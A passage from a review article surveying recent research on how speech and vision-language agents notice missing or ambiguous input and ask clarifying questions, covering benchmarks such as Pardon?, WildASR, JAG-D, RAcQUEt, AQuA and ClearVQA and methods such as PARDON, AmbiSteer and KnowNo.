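| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 65.7 | 11.2 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8 | 14.2 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 40.6 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5 | 37.7 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
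| Baichuan-Omni | 70.3 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 51.5 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 | 9.8 |

Huang and colleagues print 5.0 for Baichuan-Omni's EAR on the short dialogues, but their formula gives 5.9.

Qwen2-Audio has the second-highest R on the short dialogues, but it answered only 5.5% of the answerable questions correctly, so it may have refused often whether or not anything was missing. In Huang and colleagues' table, four of the seven models had a clearly higher R on the longer recordings, contrary to their statement that models were better at repair on the short dialogues. Gemini 2.5 is the big exception. Its R was much lower on the longer recordings, and it isn't clear why.

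Most models scored substantially higher when Huang and colleagues widened the noise to also cover the sound just before and after the answer. Telling the models to transcribe the recording before answering helped only some of them, and not much. Short gaps are a problem for spoken commands because a house number or a "not" takes a fraction of a second to say. A connection that drops for three seconds is probably safer, since the agent is more likely to notice.

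All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the voice agents of late 2026.

### Noticing without asking

Huang and colleagues write that a reply must identify the missing information and request clarification to earn full marks for repair. However, they instructed GPT-4o, which judged the replies, to give full marks to any reply that attributes the problem to the missing audio, "even if no clarification question is asked". For example, "Part of the audio is missing, so I can't determine the answer" earns the full score of 1.

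R therefore measures whether a model refrains from guessing and gives a reason. In Huang and colleagues' example of good behavior, noise covers the word "steak" and the question is about the second speaker's favorite food. The four models respond that the food isn't mentioned, that the clip is too short, or that they can't tell. None of the responses includes a question. There is little reason to ask one, because the recording is of other people's conversation and the person who typed the question may not know the answer either.

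An agent that behaved this way wouldn't send the package to the wrong house, but the package wouldn't go out until the user worked out what to do next. Asking for clarification wouldn't guarantee the right delivery either, so Ivry and colleagues count clarification and recovery as separate outcomes. *Pardon?* doesn't test recovery, because each test ends with the model's first reply.

The half marks also make R hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5's 63 on the short dialogues could mean that it named the gap in 63% of cases and guessed in the rest, or that it named the gap in 26% and refused vaguely in the other 74%. Low scores are easier to interpret. Its R of 11.2 on the longer recordings means that at least 78% of its replies scored zero.

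### Recognisers that fill the gap themselves

In a cascade, the text model may be unable to detect a gap in the recording because the speech recogniser has already filled it with other words. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers on WildASR, a collection of real speech in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It includes recordings they damaged in controlled ways and speech that is difficult for other reasons, such as children's speech. Human listeners made errors in only 4.7% of the collection.

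One clip breaks off after "so Putin took the", but a recogniser continued the sentence with "the measure of the West" and added a decision that Putin supposedly made. Another clip contains only "who identified", and the transcript reads "I don't know if I can." Recognisers mostly learn from complete sentences, so they tend to complete fragments with likely words. Tay and colleagues point out that this could mislead an agent if a user says "delete" and the transcript reads "delete all".

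They also report how often each recogniser's transcript had a meaning that the speaker hadn't expressed. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the seven.

| Language | Speech cut off early | Very short utterances |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.1–12.4% | 20.5–38.5% |
| Chinese | 14.7–38.1% | 14.7–52.6% |
| Japanese | 19.5–38.5% | 9.4–50.0% |
| Korean | 11.1–56.8% | 21.2–73.3% |

The very short utterances have fewer than six words and last about a second. They include "stop" and "next", and answers to clarifying questions are usually just as short. If an agent asks for the street number, the user will say "fifteen". Such short answers raise q, the chance that the agent is still wrong after the answer, even in a quiet room. The test may overstate the problem a little, because the recognisers got each clip without context, whereas an agent that has just asked for a number can use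 that context to interpret the answer.

WildASR also includes clipped recordings, in which the loudest parts of the sound are flattened, as happens when somebody shouts into a microphone. In one of them, "ah yeah" was transcribed as "I'm with breast." Tay and colleagues don't report how often clipping leads to invented meanings.

Noise can cause transcription errors even when it doesn't cover any speech. Tay and colleagues inserted three to five bursts of noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between stretches of speech and left every word intact. The average error rate for conversational English rose from 19.9% to 87.6%. In Japanese and Korean it rose above 100%, which is possible because added words count as errors. For people reading aloud in English, it rose only from 4.1% to 6.7%. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) gives an example from these recordings, in which a remark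 about birds that still look like a dinosaur was transcribed as "but there are other things about her that look like a".

Some of the words that a speech recogniser invents are easy to detect automatically. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a search for two signs: a word or word fragment repeated at least six times in a row, and words where a separate program detects no speech. At least one sign appeared in 54.7% of clips from a collection of noisy YouTube audio, 2.9% of clips from meetings, and 0.1% of clips from a collection with clean sound. A company that tests its recogniser only on clean recordings would therefore conclude that it hardly ever invents words. An agent could use the same two signs as a simple check, but the check would miss errors such as "fifty" in place of "fifteen".

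### Choosing which words to ask for again

Asking a user to repeat a whole command is wasteful if the agent missed only one word. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) presents a method called PARDON that picks out the doubtful words while the user is still talking. It is unrelated to the *Pardon?* benchmark.

PARDON learns from conversations that were recorded twice, by a distant microphone and by one worn by the speaker. The training works like this:

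1. The same recogniser transcribes both recordings.
2. A program aligns the two transcripts and marks each place where the distant one differs from the close one.
3. A small neural network learns to predict these marks from the distant recording alone, using only what the recogniser has processed so far.

The alignment isn't always clear. If the close transcript has "that that is" and the distant one has "that is", either "that" could be the missing one, so PARDON splits the mark between the possible places.

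The network bases its predictions on a speech detector and the recogniser's internal state, including how much probability the recogniser gave to other words. If the detector picks up a voice where the recogniser transcribed nothing, a word is probably missing. If it picks up hardly any voice where the recogniser transcribed a word, that word probably came from noise.

Most earlier methods compare the transcript with what the person said, so they learn to find every error. Parashar and colleagues want to find only the errors that a clearer recording would fix. If someone says "Knight" and the recogniser writes "Night", it will also write "Night" for the close recording, because the two words sound the same. Since the transcripts match, PARDON learns not to flag such words, and the user doesn't have to repeat "Knight" when repeating it wouldn't help.

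### From a doubtful word to a question

For each word, the network estimates e, the probability that a clean repetition would fix an error there or in the gap before it. It also estimates d, the probability that the error is a missing word and not a wrong or added one, and ℓ, the number of words missing if so. The expected number of errors that a repetition would fix is

m = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]

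Suppose a user says "Send a package to one fifteen Oak Street, please" but the transcript reads "Send a package to Oak Street please". If e = 0.8, d = 0.75 and ℓ = 2 at the word "Oak" (invented values), then m = 0.8 × (0.25 + 1.5) = 1.4.

PARDON weighs this against a penalty for making the user repeat a word and a penalty for interrupting, both measured in errors. Suppose repeating has a penalty of 0.5 and interrupting 0.7. Asking about "Oak" and the gap before it gains 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, which exceeds 0.7, so the question is worth asking. If the penalty for interrupting were 1, PARDON would leave the error uncorrected.

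PARDON waits before interrupting, because the next words may be unclear too and one question could cover them all. As it listens, it keeps a running total of the gains. If m is 0.2 for "Street" and 0.05 for "please", the total drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.15. The total is now more than 0.7 below its peak, which PARDON treats as the end of the bad stretch, so it asks, "I didn't catch what you said between 'package to' and 'Street please'. Could you repeat it?"

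The question includes the words on either side of the unclear part, so the user knows which part to repeat. When the user answers "one fifteen Oak", a language model replaces "Oak" with the answer and can't change any other word. This keeps a bad correction from affecting the rest of the transcript, though the question could confuse the user if the recogniser also got the surrounding words wrong.

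For an agent, PARDON's main weakness is that it counts every error equally. A lost "please" counts as much as a lost "fifteen", just as in word error rate. A delivery agent would have to multiply m by a measure of how much harm getting that word wrong would do, which requires knowing which words will end up in the tool call.

### How many errors it finds and removes

Parashar and colleagues tested PARDON on two collections of meetings and two of dinner parties. Each method was set so that 70% of the words it flagged were errors that a clearer recording would fix. The table shows the share of all such errors that each method found.

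| Recordings | Best other method | PARDON |
|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 (meetings) | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 44.4% | 49.4% |
| DiPCo (dinner parties) | 11.0% | 10.0% |

On NOTSOFAR-1, PARDON found 52% more errors than the best alternative. On DiPCo, a simple measure of the recogniser's uncertainty did slightly better than PARDON, probably because PARDON was trained on only 0.7 hours of DiPCo recordings. When trained instead on the 28.5 hours of CHiME-6, PARDON found 24.4% of the errors in DiPCo. A company without paired recordings of its own users could therefore start with someone else's, as long as the setting is similar.

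Even at its best, PARDON misses half the errors at this setting, and three in ten words it flags don't need repeating.

Parashar and colleagues then measured how much the questions improved the transcripts for AMI and CHiME-6. They simulated the speaker's answer with either a synthetic voice reading the correct words or the recording from the close microphone. PARDON removed up to 24% of the errors, depending on how often it interrupted. The burden in the table is the number of interruptions per minute plus 0.05 for each repeated word per minute.

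| Recordings | Word error rate before | Errors removed, synthetic answer | Errors removed, close microphone | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | 30% | 23% | 16% | 6 |
| CHiME-6 | 64% | 18% | 13% | 7 |

For AMI, this lowers the word error rate from 30% to about 23% or 25%. A burden of 6 could mean five interruptions and twenty repeated words a minute, which hardly anyone in a meeting would tolerate. The same rate of interruptions is more bearable for commands. If each command takes five seconds, it comes to about two questions for every five commands.

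Two alternatives that don't bother the user did worse. A language model that corrected the transcript using the recogniser's five best guesses removed 5% to 6% of the errors. Noise-suppression software, which Ivry and colleagues suggest testing when an agent mishears an audible number, raised the error rate on AMI from 30.0% to 32.4%. Suppression can remove parts of the speech along with the noise, so a recording that sounds cleaner to a person isn't necessarily easier for a recogniser to transcribe.

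PARDON also needed fewer interruptions than the error detectors from *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), which had a burden of 8 or 9 for the same improvements. But Parashar and colleagues didn't test the full method. They rebuilt the detectors from the published description and left out the one for comprehension errors, since repetition wouldn't fix those. The original system asks after each turn and adapts its request to the cause of the error. Its developers report a 31% reduction in word error rate, but on different tests.

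### If the repetition is noisy too

In these experiments, the "answer" is the original sentence as recorded by a close microphone, and nobody repeated anything. PARDON's training has the same limitation, because it teaches the network which errors would disappear if the microphone were closer. A user in a kitchen, however, usually answers through the same microphone from across the same room.

Whether asking a clarifying question helps depends mostly on how long the noise lasts. A car horn will have stopped by the time the user answers, so the second attempt should be much clearer. If an extractor fan is still running, the agent may mishear the answer as often as the request, which makes the question useless. PARDON asks the same question in both situations. *Proactive for Uncertainty* includes a better response to the fan, suggesting that the user change the conditions, for instance by moving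 closer or turning something off.

The quality of the answer affects the share of errors PARDON removes. On AMI, that share fell from 23% with a synthetic voice to 16% with a real voice on a good microphone, probably because the real recordings also contain hesitations and other people talking. Tay and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared real children's speech with synthetic versions of the same sentences. Whisper, a widely used recogniser, had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real speech. A distant microphone would presumably lower PARDON's 16% further. But people may speak more carefully when asked to repeat something, which the simulation doesn't capture.

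Parashar and colleagues give examples of errors that occurred even with the close microphone. In one, the speaker's answer was transcribed as "For hell yeah, the whistle", and the corrector left the faulty transcript unchanged. In another, PARDON asked about the word "menu", which was already correct. The speaker's answer was also transcribed correctly, as "Menu", but the language model then deleted the word from the transcript. Unnecessary questions can therefore introduce errors into a correct transcript as well as annoy the user.

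An empty answer is even riskier. If PARDON gets no answer to its question, it deletes the words it asked about. This makes sense in the simulation, where an empty answer means there was nothing to hear in that stretch. But a real user may stay silent because they didn't hear the question, as apparently happened in Portland. In the Oak Street example, PARDON would remove "Oak" as well. An agent should keep the words marked as uncertain and hold the order until somebody answers.

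Parashar and colleagues also warn that people with accents that are rare in the training data could be interrupted more often, though they haven't measured this. The agent would at least be checking more where it makes errors, whereas the agents in Ray and Barres's test didn't check more often for the caller voice they understood worst.

### Corrections that start with the user

If a system transcribes "Knight" as "Night", repeating the word won't help because the two sound the same, but the user can say that it starts with a K. *Interactive ASR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts such corrections by voice. The system never asks questions, so the user has to see or hear the mistake and say what is wrong. A language model then finds the faulty words, infers what the user meant, and replaces only those words.

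Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with a language model that played the user and was given the correct sentence. After each round, a judge compared the transcript with that sentence, and the simulated user made another correction if the meaning was still wrong. A speech synthesiser imitated the original speaker's voice. The table shows the share of sentences transcribed with the wrong meaning.

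| Corrections made | English | Chinese | Chinese mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 15.6% | 26.9% |
| One | 6.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Two | 3.7% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| Up to ten | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The first correction fixed 57% to 70% of the faulty sentences, while the second fixed only about 40% of those that remained. The remaining sentences are harder to fix, often for the same reason in each round. In the few that were still wrong after ten rounds, the recogniser had usually kept transcribing the corrections incorrectly.

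A follow-up, *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), tested corrections on speech with many names and mixed languages. They again reduced errors of meaning much more than errors in individual words.

The figures are close to a best case, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. One model, Qwen3-32B, acted as the user, the corrector and the judge, so the corrector received instructions written by the same model. The simulated user also caught every mistake that the judge did. A real user has to read or listen to the transcript and can easily miss fluent but invented text, like the example about Putin. The voice agents in Ray and Barres's test of names and codes corrected only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked, although exact spellings are also harder to recover than the meaning of a sentence.

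Wang, Zhu and colleagues also switched off the step that determines whether the user is correcting the last sentence or saying something new, because everything in their simulation was a correction. In normal use this step comes first, and it matters a great deal once the system can act. Suppose a user has just ordered a delivery to 50 Oak Street and now says "fifteen Oak Street". If the agent treats this as a new request, it will leave the wrong order in place and send a second package.

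## Pictures with more than one possible target

If a person tells a robot to "take that mug" and there are two mugs on the table, the command has referential ambiguity, as with the two cups in the first section. Repeating the command wouldn't resolve it. Unless the person also points, the robot has to notice that there are two mugs and find out which one the person means.

People sometimes ask about an object in a picture without making clear which one they mean. In *IRIS* (2026), which studied eye movements as a clue to what people mean, two participants each asked about a mug in a picture of two mugs, though the researchers had reserved that picture for ambiguous questions.

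### Ambiguity in the words and in the picture

Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, present a benchmark called JAG-D, with 480 Japanese instructions to a robot. Each comes with a picture from the robot's point of view and a short conversation leading up to the instruction. GPT-5.1 wrote the text, and two native speakers checked and corrected it. In 248 cases the instruction fits only one object. The other 232 are ambiguous in one of four ways:

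- Same object: "pass me the mug", with more than one mug in view.
- Same attribute: "pass me the white object", with several white things in view.
- Pronoun: "put it on the table", where nothing in the instruction explains "it".
- Zero anaphora: the speaker leaves the object out. A Japanese speaker can say just "pass" and rely on the conversation for the rest.

A model can recognise the last two kinds from the words alone. For the first two, it also has to look at the picture, since "pass me the mug" is clear when there is only one mug in the room.

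Five vision-language models labelled each pair of picture and instruction as ambiguous or not, without access to the conversation. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model labelled correctly when its prompt included a few examples.

| Model | Clear | Same object | Same attribute | Pronoun | Zero anaphora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 94.4 | 32.8 | 54.5 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Gemma3 | 85.9 | 39.7 | 52.7 | 96.7 | 93.1 |
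| LLM-jp VILA | 67.3 | 46.6 | 54.5 | 47.5 | 63.8 |
| Sarashina2 | 7.7 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 100 | 100 |
| EvoVLM-JP | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Qwen3-VL recognised 97% to 100% of the ambiguities caused by wording, but only a third of those caused by duplicate objects. If it acted on its own labels when there were two mugs, for example, it would take one without asking in two out of three cases.

EvoVLM-JP called all 480 instructions ambiguous, so it found every ambiguous one. A robot that relied on it would ask a question every time, even for the 248 clear instructions. Sarashina2 did almost the same when the prompt included examples, but without them it called nearly every instruction clear. Its answers therefore depended on the prompt and hardly at all on the picture.

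The prompt also changed the results of the better models. Without examples, Qwen3-VL recognised 6.9% of the duplicate objects with English instructions and 56.9% with Japanese ones, but with the Japanese ones it also wrongly flagged 17% of the clear instructions, up from 6% in the table. With Japanese examples, Gemma3 recognised 77.6% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 35% of the clear instructions. To a large extent, these prompts only changed how readily a model answered "ambiguous", so a robot that notices more duplicates in this way will also ask more needless questions.

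### What the earlier conversation settles

In a second test, Cecchinato and colleagues had models draw a box around the object the person wanted, first from the instruction alone and then with the conversation as well. Here are the percentages of boxes Qwen3-VL placed correctly.

| Instruction | Without conversation | With conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88 | 88 |
| Same object | 55 | 62 |
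| Same attribute | 53 | 67 |
| Pronoun | 21 | 64 |
| Zero anaphora | 24 | 84 |

When somebody says only "pass", the missing noun is usually in the conversation. When somebody asks for a mug and the picture shows two, the conversation has to include a detail that tells them apart, such as a position, and the model must match that detail to the picture. Without the conversation, Qwen3-VL found 55% of the 58 duplicate objects, about what it would get by picking one of two at random. With the conversation, it found only four more.

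The benchmark may partly explain this weak result, because some of its conversations deliberately leave the instruction ambiguous. In one, the robot remarks that there are two white mugs, and the person agrees that they look similar and then asks for "the mug". By the published totals, 58 of the 232 ambiguous instructions come with such a conversation, but Cecchinato and colleagues don't break these down by type. If most of them involve duplicate objects, even a perfect model would often have to guess.

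The content of the conversation clearly mattered, since almost all of the benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced it with an irrelevant conversation of the same length. Shuffling the turns did little harm. Keeping only the robot's lines preserved about 91% of the benefit, and keeping only the person's preserved 73%. In the published examples, the robot often describes an object and asks whether that is the one, and the person just says yes. An agent that remembers only what its user said would therefore lose much of the useful description.

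### Which object a model picks

Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024), in *RAcQUEt*, looked at what models do when nobody tells them to watch for ambiguity. They wrote 500 questions about photographs, such as "What color is the bus?" for a picture with three buses, and sorted the replies into three classes:

- Explicit replies ask which bus is meant or describe more than one.
- Implicit replies choose one but identify it, as in "The bus in the middle is blue", so the person can notice a misunderstanding.
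- High-risk replies give an answer such as "The bus is red" and nothing else.

Four people answered 25 of the questions, and 91% of their replies were explicit, split about evenly between clarifying questions and lists. For GPT-4o, the best model, 43% of replies were explicit. The models' explicit replies were lists, not clarifying questions. The LLaVA models and Qwen-VL-Chat gave high-risk replies more than 79% of the time.

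When a model described only one object, it usually picked the largest or the most central one. Three models did so in 76% to 78% of such replies, compared with the 45% to 52% expected from random choice. A robot that chose this way might take a different mug depending on where it was standing.

Some models mentioned other possible objects in their reasoning but left them out of their answers. When Testoni and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, its reasoning mentioned several possible objects in 69% of cases. But none of the three models tested this way acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 16% of its final answers. Adding "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question" to the prompt made GPT-4o explicitly acknowledge the ambiguity more often and Molmo, another model, less often. It hardly ever led to a clarifying question.

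A wrong guess about people can also be discriminatory. For a second set of 240 questions, the researchers generated pictures of two people who differed in gender, ethnicity or disability, and asked, for example, what "the rational person" was wearing. Nothing in the picture shows who is rational. The models mostly described the person who fit the stereotype, in this example the man. An agent told to give a document to "the person in charge" could make the same mistake without anyone seeing how it had chosen.

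### Asking or listing the possibilities

When a question could refer to several objects, describing them all can be quicker than asking which one the user means. In an invented example, a voice assistant needs three seconds to describe one object, and nine seconds to ask "Which one?", hear the reply and describe the right object. Describing every object takes six seconds if there are two, nine if there are three and 15 if there are five, so asking is quicker only when there are more than three.

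*AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) is a benchmark built around a similar rule. Each object in a photograph is scored by its size (70%) and its position relative to the centre (30%), and objects above a certain score count as prominent. If a picture has one prominent object, a model should assume that "this" refers to it and answer directly. With two or three, it should list the answers, and with five or more, it should ask for clarification. A fourth group of questions is unambiguous and is included to check whether models are needlessly cautious.

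The rule for a single prominent object does not apply to the habit that Testoni and colleagues criticised, which was choosing by size. They had deliberately avoided pictures in which one object stood out, so the differences in size were too small for a model to infer what the person meant.

People largely agree with the benchmark's rule in easy cases. Jang and Kim asked three people per example, for 200 examples, whether to answer directly, give a list or ask a question. The majority chose the prescribed response in 98 of the 100 cases that called for a direct answer, but in only 32 of the 50 that called for a list and 32 of the 50 that called for a question. Most of the disagreement concerned pictures with three or four candidates, or cases where one object stood out to people. A model that scored 100% would therefore follow the rule more strictly than people do.

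Listing also works better for answers than for actions. "One player is running and the other is fielding" fully answers a question about what "this player" is doing. A robot could bring both mugs, but a screen agent can't press both "Cancel" buttons and let the user choose afterwards. Before acting, an agent should turn its list into a question, such as "The blue mug or the white one?" This is easier to answer than "Which mug?" and shows the user which mugs the agent has seen.

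### Training a model to ask

Most vision-language models learn from examples in which every question gets an answer, so they get little practice at asking for clarification. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) created examples for this practice from questions with known answers. They used GPT-4 to make each question vaguer, for instance by removing the words that identified an object, and to write a suitable clarifying question. The resulting benchmark, ClearVQA, also covers misspelled names and questions that leave out what the user wants to know.

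The researchers trained an open model, LLaVA-1.5, in two stages. It first learned to imitate examples of clarifying questions and direct answers, then learned from pairs of replies in which one was better. The better reply was a clarifying question when the user's question was ambiguous and a direct answer when it was clear. In the clear cases, the worse reply was a clarifying question, so the training also discouraged the model from asking when it didn't need to.

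Jian and colleagues tested the trained model on equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions. GPT-4V and GPT-4o had no training for this task, only a prompt to ask for clarification if a question seemed ambiguous. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Share of its questions that were warranted | Needless questions per 100 clear ones |
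|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, prompt | 33% | 88% | 5 |
| GPT-4o, prompt | 44% | 71% | 19 |
| LLaVA 13B, trained | 54% | 94% | 4 |

The trained model asked clarifying questions more often than GPT-4o when they were needed, and asked far fewer unnecessary ones. Human reviewers also found its questions clearer, although it was slightly more likely to mention something that wasn't in the picture. GPT-4o tended to ask the user for more context, which left most of the clarifying to the user.

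The trained 13B model answered ambiguous questions more accurately when it could ask a clarifying question first, scoring 37.9 compared with 31.6 when it had to answer at once. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gain, the researchers replaced the clarifying exchange with a description of the picture. The model then scored 33.3, so most of the gain came from the exchange.

A score of 37.9 is still low, partly because the model failed to ask about almost half of the ambiguous questions. The simulated user could also answer only "yes" or "no", and the model had at most three attempts. With two mugs, a "no" shows that the user means the other one. With five equally likely mugs, the model would find the right one within three attempts only 60% of the time. After three wrong guesses, the software discarded the exchange and had the model answer the original question, although the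 three "no" replies had narrowed the choice to two mugs.

The trained model asked a clarifying question in response to 41% of 400 ambiguous questions written by people, compared with 54% of the artificial ones. Real questions are probably unclear in more ways than the three covered in its training.

### Steering a model toward a question

Training needs examples and a model whose weights the developer can change. Prompts are cheaper, but models differ in how well they follow them. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, tested a third method, activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes a reply and leaves its weights alone. It works as follows:

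1. For each picture and ambiguous question, the researchers prepare two replies. One asks which person or object is meant, and the other simply picks one.
2. They put both replies into a multiple-choice prompt as options A and B, and run the model once with each letter as the answer. The two texts are identical except for that letter.
3. At a given layer of the model, they record the activations, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. These are h⁺ for the reply that asks and h⁻ for the reply that picks.
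4. They average the differences over all N examples:

v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The reply that asks is option A about as often as option B, so the effect of the letter largely cancels out. The average difference v then points from picking toward asking. While the model writes a new reply, the software adds a multiple of v to the activations at each step:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward asking, and a negative one toward answering directly. In a toy example where activations have only two numbers, if h⁺ averages (3, 1) and h⁻ averages (1, 1), then v = (2, 0), and α = 0.5 changes an activation of (1.5, 4) to (2.5, 4). Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the researchers changed them at five neighbouring layers.

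They tested three open models with about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. On 300 ambiguous questions from ClearVQA, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification at these rates:

| Method | Clarification rate |
|---|---|
| Steering | 0.03 |
| Prompt | 0.44 |
| Prompt and steering | 0.92 |

With both the prompt and steering, Qwen3-VL did very well on ambiguous questions alone. On a balanced set of clear and ambiguous questions, however, it handled only 51% appropriately, while a model that always asked or never asked would score 50%. The method had made Qwen3-VL ask for clarification on almost every question, much like EvoVLM-JP in the robot test.

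Riedler and colleagues also used questions from AQuA to steer the models toward listing. On average across all models and both tasks, combining the prompt with steering produced the desired question or list for 86% of ambiguous inputs, but also an unnecessary one for 66% of clear inputs.

The full method, AmbiSteer, therefore adds a classifier that predicts whether the picture and question are ambiguous before the model replies. It uses Qwen3-VL's activations. α is positive if the classifier predicts ambiguity and negative otherwise. The rate of needless questions and lists fell to 17%, and the rate of warranted ones fell to 74%. The share of inputs that the models handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0% on average. The simplest alternative, a prompt without steering, reached 61.6%, so AmbiSteer's gain over it was about 15 points.

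### Why noticing remains the bottleneck

When Riedler and colleagues replaced the classifier's predictions with the correct labels for whether to ask a clarifying question or answer, Qwen3-VL's score on ClearVQA rose from 74% to 93%. The model could do either as needed once it had the right label. The classifier was right about only 77% of the ClearVQA questions, compared with 94% of those in AQuA.

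AQuA's higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier given only the text of the question was right 84% of the time on AQuA, compared with 59% on ClearVQA. Jang and Kim had kept words such as "this" and "that" out of their clear questions, so a classifier can often get the answer from the wording alone. ClearVQA is a better test of cases like the two mugs, because its questions more often require the picture.

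An annotator working for Riedler and colleagues reviewed 1,928 of ClearVQA's supposedly ambiguous questions about objects and people, and judged only 51.6% to be truly ambiguous. Another 33% had a clear answer, and the rest were doubtful or of poor quality. The AmbiSteer tests left out the doubtful and poor ones and counted the clear ones as clear. Jian and colleagues had volunteers check their test questions, but if some clear ones slipped through, models were marked down for not asking a clarifying question when none was needed.

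Lists can also contain errors. A reviewer checked 50 replies per model to ambiguous AQuA questions. Depending on the model, 26 to 31 replies gave a factually correct list, and another 9 to 16 gave a list with errors, such as something that wasn't in the picture. If a robot offers a choice between a blue mug and a red one when both are blue, the user will have trouble answering.

A developer can adjust the balance between needless and missed questions by changing how certain the classifier must be. Some kitchen robots do this with a threshold calibrated on test cases. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies generally don't provide for closed models. A developer without that access could still let a separate classifier choose between a prompt that says "ask" and one that says "answer directly", but Riedler and colleagues didn't test this.

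### Whether larger models do better

The AmbiSteer results come from models with about 8 billion parameters, and Riedler and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would respond the same way. Jang and Kim report that two larger models without steering, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often gave overconfident answers to AQuA's ambiguous questions. In one example with several baseball bats, such models chose one, such as the bat in the foreground.

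After Jang and Kim trained them for AQuA, models with 2 and 3 billion parameters did better on it than GPT-5. However, their training examples followed the benchmark's own rule about when to list possible answers and when to ask for clarification. GPT-5 had not been trained on such examples, and even people often disagreed with the rule. The comparison therefore shows that a small model can learn a policy for handling ambiguity, but not that it understands pictures better than GPT-5.

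The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.5. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gave models instructions to place pieces, either with an image of the scene or with text only. The table shows how often they responded to an instruction with a clarifying question.

| Model | With an image | With text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

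GPT-5.5 produced clarifying questions less than half as often as GPT-5, so newer models don't necessarily produce more of them. Some of the instructions were clear, so a low rate isn't a fault in itself. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 produced so few questions that the researchers couldn't show they were reliably directed at the ambiguous pieces.

All three models asked more often when they spread their estimates of the intended piece over several pieces. This suggests that large models have some usable sense of their uncertainty, and that developers could make better use of it by changing when the model acts on it. The models also became more likely to do nothing as the instructions became more ambiguous. This avoids moving the wrong piece, but unless the model also asks a question, the person has to guess why nothing happened.

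The available comparison gives little sign that prompting models to ask for clarification helps the largest ones more than the small ones. It still might, since the largest models tend to follow instructions better. With such a prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on about 44% of ClearVQA's ambiguous questions, the same share as GPT-4o in the earlier test. However, the two tests used different selections of questions, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

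### Showing the user the result first

"Tidy the desk up" takes more than the one word needed to choose between two mugs to clarify, because it leaves open where every book and pen should go. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks about such details before it shows a result. The user provides a photograph and a vague request. A chatbot based on Llama 3.2 asks questions, such as whether the books should go on the shelf or stay stacked on the table, until it judges that it has enough information. It then writes a description of the desired arrangement.

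Other software finds the objects in the photograph, moves or removes them, and fills in the gaps. The user sees the edited picture and can approve it or ask for changes, much as a caller can confirm or correct a number read back over the phone. The picture can also reveal mistakes that a spoken summary would hide, because "the books are on the shelf" could be true even if they are on the wrong shelf.

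Six people tried the system on three scenes and rated how well the final picture matched what they intended, on a scale from 1 to 5. Bekris and colleagues compared the system with Gemini 2.0, which received only the vague request, and with a combination in which Gemini drew the picture from CLARA's description.

| System | Matches intention | Satisfied with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
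| CLARA | 2.90 | 3.37 |
| CLARA's questions, Gemini's picture | 2.97 | 3.17 |

The two systems that asked questions scored about the same for intention, so the questions seem to have mattered more than the choice of image software. But Gemini received no clarification from the users, so the study mainly shows that asking users what they want works better than guessing. CLARA's rating of 2.90 is slightly below the middle of the scale. The work dates from early 2025, and image generators have improved since.

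No robot moved anything in this study. A user might approve a picture of an arrangement that a robot can't produce, or reject a good plan because the software drew it badly. For the two mugs, an agent with a screen can outline one mug in the camera image instead of generating a picture, then wait for the user to confirm before reaching for it.

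## A kitchen robot deciding whether to ask

Someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Putting the metal one in could damage the microwave or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. The user chooses a success rate, such as 85%, and KnowNo calculates how uncertain the robot must be before it asks.

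### From a command to a short list

KnowNo's robot plans with a language model that doesn't see the kitchen. The model reads the command and a text description of the scene, which can come from an object detector. The robot then decides as follows:

1. The model writes four different next steps, labelled A to D, such as "put plastic bowl in microwave" and "put metal bowl in microwave". The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
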